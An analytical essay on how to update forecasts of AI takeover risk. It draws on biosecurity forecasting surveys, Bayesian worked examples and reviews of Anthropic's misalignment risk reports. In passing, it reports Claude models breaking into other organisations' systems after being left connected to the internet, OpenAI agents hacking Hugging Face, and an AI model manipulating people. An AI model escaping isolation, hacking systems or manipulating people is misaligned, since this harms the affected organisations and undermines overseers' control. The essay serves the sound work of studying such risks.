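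People who worry about takeover tend to remember AI's sudden successes. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, write that once the world has found a way to automate a computational task, computers have generally become far better at it than people. They cite board games and protein structure prediction, where AI spent little or no time at the level of top professionals before overtaking them. But this pattern leaves out tasks that nobody has managed to automate. It also covers only computation, and AI has progressed more slowly in physical work. Waymo spent more than a decade teaching its cars to drive before it opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public (Skorburg, 2026, *Will AI Harm Us?*).

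The same side has a record of predicting technology too early. Yudkowsky, for example, guessed that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. Company executives have done no better. In April 2019, Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. By comparison, Waymo's recall in late 2026 covered 4,488 cars.

Sceptics can also misuse these examples by remembering the missed date and forgetting what happened later. Skorburg reports that by June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Sceptics were right in 2019 if they said a fleet of a million driverless taxis was many years away, but not if they said driverless taxis would never work.

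Both sides also change their claims after the original ones fail. A sceptic might say that AI could never predict how proteins fold, then that folding was easy and the real test was designing proteins, then that designing proteins was easy and the real test was molecular machines. Someone worried about AI might start with a takeover by nanotechnology, then say that the argument never depended on nanotechnology. Forecasters can reasonably change a claim after learning something, but they should still count the old claim as a failure.

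Sceptics sometimes appear to have changed their position when they have not. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that access to biological information is only one part of the risk, because someone must also physically test and release the material before anyone is harmed. A few months later, o3 matched the virologists. That result did not refute the argument, because the paper had not predicted that AI would do badly on tests of knowledge. A sceptic who had predicted this, and decided only after the result that bench work was what mattered, would deserve less credit for the results of the novice trial.

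People who score their own predictions have a motive to be generous. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an essay marking a year since the book came out, recall how AI agents learned to automate hours of software work, hack companies and get onto the internet. They also mention an Anthropic model that manipulated people, which matters for an AI that needs accomplices. These events are strong evidence about isolation and computer security, but little evidence about whether robots could repair a power line.

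### Experts who expected too little of AI

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has run two surveys on AI and biology. In both, most participants were wrong about AI, but in opposite directions.

The earlier survey, summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, covered 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 per cent.

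Participants then estimated how the risk would change with each of 13 capabilities AI might gain. One was matching the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The median expert thought the annual risk would rise fivefold, to 1.5 per cent, if AI did that. The generalists gave similar answers.

Most participants did not expect AI to reach this level until after 2030, and the experts expected most of the listed abilities between 2030 and 2040. The institute then worked with SecureBio to compare o3 with five teams of virologists, and found that o3 already matched the top team. AI had probably also met another of the conditions, strong performance on long questions about creating biological threats.

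The survey is also a reason not to treat 1.5 per cent as inevitable. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus, but expected two safeguards together to bring it back down to 0.4 per cent. AI companies would have to keep their most capable models private and protect them against attempts to get around their restrictions, and suppliers of made-to-order DNA would have to check their customers and orders. The second safeguard deliberately uses a physical bottleneck, since an attacker who knows exactly what to do still has to get the material from somewhere.

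### Experts who expected too much of AI

The later survey was about Active Site's trial of novices in a wet lab. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks. The group consisted of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts.

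| Median prediction | Success with internet alone | Success with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 participants | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates and virologists did worst, but the groups were small and the order might differ in another survey.

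The virologists look better if we score them on how much difference they expected AI to make. Their medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by about 1.3, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. Hong and colleagues' combined analysis of all five tasks put the effect at about 1.4, with a wide margin of error. The virologists' main mistake was expecting beginners to find the work much easier than they did, with or without AI.

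Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents learned the trial's result and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18 to 0.10 per cent.

Thirty people learned this surprising result and did not change their estimate at all. One possible reason is that the question covered accidental laboratory leaks as well as deliberate attacks, and a trial of novices is weak evidence about leaks or about attackers who already have laboratory training. Someone who thought most of the risk came from these sources had good reason to change their estimate only slightly.

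### Why the two mistakes do not cancel out

Forecasters need separate estimates for success on a written test and success at the bench, because the two depend on different things. A forecaster who concluded from the earlier survey that experts underestimate AI, and so brought all their dates forward, would have made worse predictions of the novice trial. Concluding from that trial that experts overestimate AI would not help predict the next written test either.

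The people who predicted the novice trial's results gave their first answers after o3 had matched the top virologists, so the condition for the 1.5 per cent estimate had already been met. Their median was still 0.3 per cent, for a slightly broader kind of event that included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The surveys had different mixes of participants, and some people may have expected safeguards to work. Others may have decided that the virology test mattered less than it had seemed to when AI could not pass it. Whatever the reason, a conditional forecast is useful only if people are prepared to follow it once the condition is met.

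### How much should one failure count?

Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability for updating beliefs, helps to keep changes of mind in proportion. In terms of odds, it is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a strong physical barrier exists, meaning a shortage that would delay any AI takeover for decades. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Sceptics then predict that AI will not manage some task by a certain date, but it does. If that success was half as likely with the barrier as without it, the odds fall to 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75/1.75, or 43 per cent.

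| What happens to the predictions | Calculation | Odds | Probability of a strong barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 1.5 | 60% |
| One fails | 1.5 × 0.5 | 0.75 | 43% |
| Three fail independently | 1.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.19 | 16% |
| Three fail for the same reason | 1.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.61 | 38% |
| One fails, then another comes true | 1.5 × 0.5 × 2 | 1.5 | 60% |

If three predictions fail for the same reason, together they are little stronger evidence than a single failure. For example, AI might manage three biology tasks because all three could draw on the same public database. Once it had managed one, anyone would have expected it to manage the others, whether or not there was a strong barrier elsewhere. The second and third failures therefore have likelihood ratios of 0.9, close to 1.

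In the last row, a forecaster whose probability of a strong barrier has fallen to 43 per cent sees another of the sceptics' predictions come true. If that outcome was twice as likely with a strong barrier as without one, the forecaster should go back up to 60 per cent. People who have just announced that the debate is over may find it hard to raise their estimate again.

Real failures can share a cause too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. In each case, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Suppose a forecaster is initially 60 per cent sure that AI companies can keep a model offline when they try. Treating the incidents as four independent failures, each with a likelihood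 ratio of 0.5, would cut this to 9 per cent. But all four happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner, so they are much closer to one failure than to four. The OpenAI agents' hack of Hugging Face adds more evidence than a second Claude incident does, because those agents belonged to another company.

Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. Such a search is useful because people otherwise hear only about failures. But most of the transcripts did not test whether a model could escape, so four in 481 million is not the rate at which isolation fails. An earlier, narrower search had also missed one of the four incidents.

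A change of mind about the barrier should usually lead to a smaller change of mind about takeover. Suppose, again for illustration, that the forecaster puts the chance of a takeover by some date at 2 per cent if there is a strong barrier and 10 per cent if there is not. At 60 per cent confidence in the barrier, the overall chance is

0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10% = 5.2%

The forecaster's probability of a takeover is 6.6 per cent at 43 per cent confidence and 8.7 per cent at 16 per cent confidence. After three independent failures, the forecaster still thinks a takeover is unlikely, because AI might not try to take over, or people might stop it in ways that don't depend on physical limits.

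### When an objection holds

An objection can hold for years without giving us much reason to believe it, if its opponents also expected it to hold that long. Suppose that in 2024 sceptics gave a 99 per cent chance that robots would still be unable to run a factory alone in 2026, and their opponents gave a 95 per cent chance. The likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. If that prediction comes true, someone who was 60 per cent confident in the sceptics should become about 61 per cent confident.

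Cotra's and Lee's forecasts allow a sharper test. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not exist within ten years, and Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty. Neither gave an exact probability for the ten-year period, so this example assumes 55 per cent for Cotra and 5 per cent for Lee. It also assumes a forecaster who starts out 60 per cent confident that Lee's view is the better guide.

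| By 2036 | Chance on Cotra's view | Chance on Lee's view | Confidence in Lee's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficient AI exists | 55% | 5% | 12% |
| It does not exist | 45% | 95% | 76% |

If self-sufficient AI arrives by 2036, forecasters should lose most of their confidence in Lee. If it does not, they should become only moderately more confident in him. Cotra also thought there was a fair chance that it would take longer, so its absence in 2036 would not prove her wrong.

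A failure is also stronger evidence when people tried hard to succeed. Active Site's novices made a serious attempt, so their low success rate is evidence about the AI of mid-2025. Without the trial, the lack of AI-trained virus makers would have been much weaker evidence, since hardly anyone would have been trying to become one. Similarly, we can learn little about self-sufficiency from the lack of chip factories that run without people, because their owners have no reason to test whether they could.

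### From one limit to another

A forecaster should first update on the limit that someone has tested. AlphaFold showed that AI could predict protein structures, so it should greatly change forecasters' views of that limit. It should change their views of another limit only to the extent that the two have a common cause.

AlphaFold learned from a large public database of protein structures, so its success is relevant to other problems with similar data, such as predicting the properties of well-studied materials. It is much less relevant to robot hands, because there is very little good data on touch. If robots become dexterous because companies collect that data, it would suggest that missing data was the main obstacle in both cases.

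Some discoveries would affect several objections at once. The most important might be an AI that could become good at an unfamiliar physical task after a few hours of practice. It would weaken the objections about tacit knowledge in chip factories, robots' control software and running original experiments, but it would not make cells grow faster or produce more gearboxes.

Often we don't know whether two limits share a cause. Suppose a forecaster is 60 per cent sure that robots' hands will be a lasting obstacle, and then AI overcomes some other obstacle. If the two have the same cause, the forecaster should fall to 43 per cent, and if they do not, the forecaster should stay at 60. Someone who thinks there is a one in four chance of a common cause should end up at roughly

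0.25 × 43% + 0.75 × 60% = 56%

This is a small change, but ignoring the other result entirely would also be a mistake.

### Was it delayed or prevented?

Years without success make it more likely that something is impossible, but they also make it more likely that it is merely slow. Suppose a forecaster considers three possibilities for some technology that an AI would need:

| Possibility | Starting probability | Chance of still having no success in 2030 | New probability |
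|---|---|---|---|
| It arrives early | 40% | 50% | 25% |
| It arrives after 2030 | 40% | 100% | 50% |
| It never arrives | 20% | 100% | 25% |

The last column is each starting probability multiplied by the chance next to it, then divided by the sum of those products, 0.8. No success by 2030 raises the probability of "never" from 20 to 25 per cent, but "after 2030" is still twice as likely as "never", as it was at the start. Because waiting alone cannot distinguish the two, someone would have to find out why the technology had not arrived. Continued small improvements by engineers, for example, would favour delay, while a proof that no material was strong enough would favour prevention.

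A single success proves that something is possible, but it may leave the date of a larger technology very uncertain. If a robot folds one kind of fabric, we know that robots can fold that fabric, but we still need to know how long it will take to build robots for everything else.

Forecasters should therefore give at least the probability that something will ever happen and a date by which they expect it if it does. The experts who thought AI would match top virologists after 2030 got the date badly wrong, but they had not said it would never happen. The people who expected driverless taxis to be widespread by 2020 were also wrong about the date, but they were right that the cars would work. If both groups had said only "unlikely soon" or "inevitable", it would be hard to say what either had got wrong.

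Changing a forecast from "prevented" to "delayed by ten years" can matter more for takeover risk than shortening the delay from ten years to five. People need do nothing if physical limits prevent a takeover, but they have to use the time if those limits only delay it. If they waste that time, it may matter little whether they had ten years or five.

### Writing it down in advance

Forecasters can best avoid changing their standards after a test by writing down beforehand what each result would make them believe. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to do this for a repeat of Active Site's trial in 2026. If 25 per cent of the AI group and 5 per cent of the internet group succeeded, the median estimate of annual outbreak risk would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3 per cent. Each extra percentage point of successful novices would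 add about 0.02 percentage points to the estimate.

After seeing the first result, the forecasters also predicted what a repeat would find. Their median forecast was that 7 per cent of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts fell in a narrow range, between 6 and 7.5 per cent. Rodriguez and colleagues had reason to expect a bigger improvement, because they found that newer models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes.

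A trial of the same size could barely detect the change the forecasters expected. Four people succeeded in 2025. In a group of 77, 7 per cent is about five people and 11 per cent is eight or nine. Only a large jump, such as to 25 per cent (19 people), would be clear evidence that something had changed. It would be sensible to decide, before anyone runs the trial again, that six or seven successes will not change anyone's mind much in either direction.

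Written predictions are also more useful if outsiders can check them. In an October 2026 reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had strong biological safeguards partly because it had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials". This is a reason to treat the table's score for novices as provisional. But Amodei was defending the company's record and did not describe the trials in that passage, so readers cannot tell from it whether they involved novices or experts, or bench work or written answers. A forecaster might reasonably lower their confidence in the objection a little, then wait for details before updating further.

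Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not publish structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly verify or falsify. She also writes that it is hard to tell whether their models have simply learned to do well on tests of good behaviour. She thinks it is hard to confidently put an upper limit on the risk even for the next few months.

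A useful prediction would specify the task, the AI, the scarce input, the date and how much each possible result should change the forecaster's confidence. For example, a sceptic could write, "I am 80 per cent sure that no more than 10 per cent of AI-assisted novices will complete the three core tasks in a trial run with the best models of 2027. If more than 25 per cent do, I will halve my confidence that bench skill protects us." The sceptic would also have to say in advance how to update on a result between those two figures, such as 15 per cent.

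### Reassurance that expires

Forecasters also have to decide how long to rely on a reassuring result. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that its models, as they stood in July, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means having goals their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models could not do enough damage. Safeguards and alignment training gave them much less reason for confidence.

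The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk, so the verdict is less reassuring. Suppose such methods would produce a low-risk verdict 90 per cent of the time when the risk was low and 60 per cent of the time when it was not. The likelihood ratio would then be only 1.5, and someone who was 60 per cent sure that the risk was low should become 69 per cent sure. The review was also fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

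A verdict that rests on limited capabilities goes out of date as the models improve. Kinniment and colleagues found that the length of software task AI can complete was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would have grown by a factor of about 1.8 between mid-July, the date the verdict applies to, and 20 October, when METR published it. For a margin of safety that shrinks as a capability grows,

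time left = doubling time × log₂(dangerous level / current level)

Suppose a model would become dangerous once it could handle tasks four times as long as it can now. That would take two doublings, or 7.2 months. If the threshold were sixteen times as long, it would take 14.4 months, so a margin four times as large adds only about seven months. Task length is a poor measure of an AI's ability to deceive people or hide what it is doing, and those skills might grow more slowly or more suddenly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility of sudden changes with scale among its limitations.

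There are already signs that the margin is shrinking. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's report, says that the company had rated the misalignment risk "very low" in its previous report. It adds that Anthropic kept its rating for the risks of automated AI research at "low" but with less conviction, because its models were reaching the top of its best task-based tests. A test can't show what a model is unable to do once the model gets nearly everything right. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

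Physical limits can be reassuring for longer, but how long depends on the limit. If an AI would need four times as many robots as exist now, and the number doubles every year, that limit lasts two years. If it would need a result from patients after five years of treatment, a more capable AI would still have to wait five years. Skorburg thinks the gap between what AI agents can do and how reliably they do it protects people from a takeover "for now", and expects the gap to close.

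It would therefore be a mistake in 2027 to cite METR's review as evidence that the latest AI is safe. Anthropic handled this better in 2025, when it argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. As METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains, Anthropic also specified which future models the argument would cover. A sceptic who relies on a physical limit could likewise say how many robots, how much laboratory automation or how able an AI it would take for the argument to stop applying.
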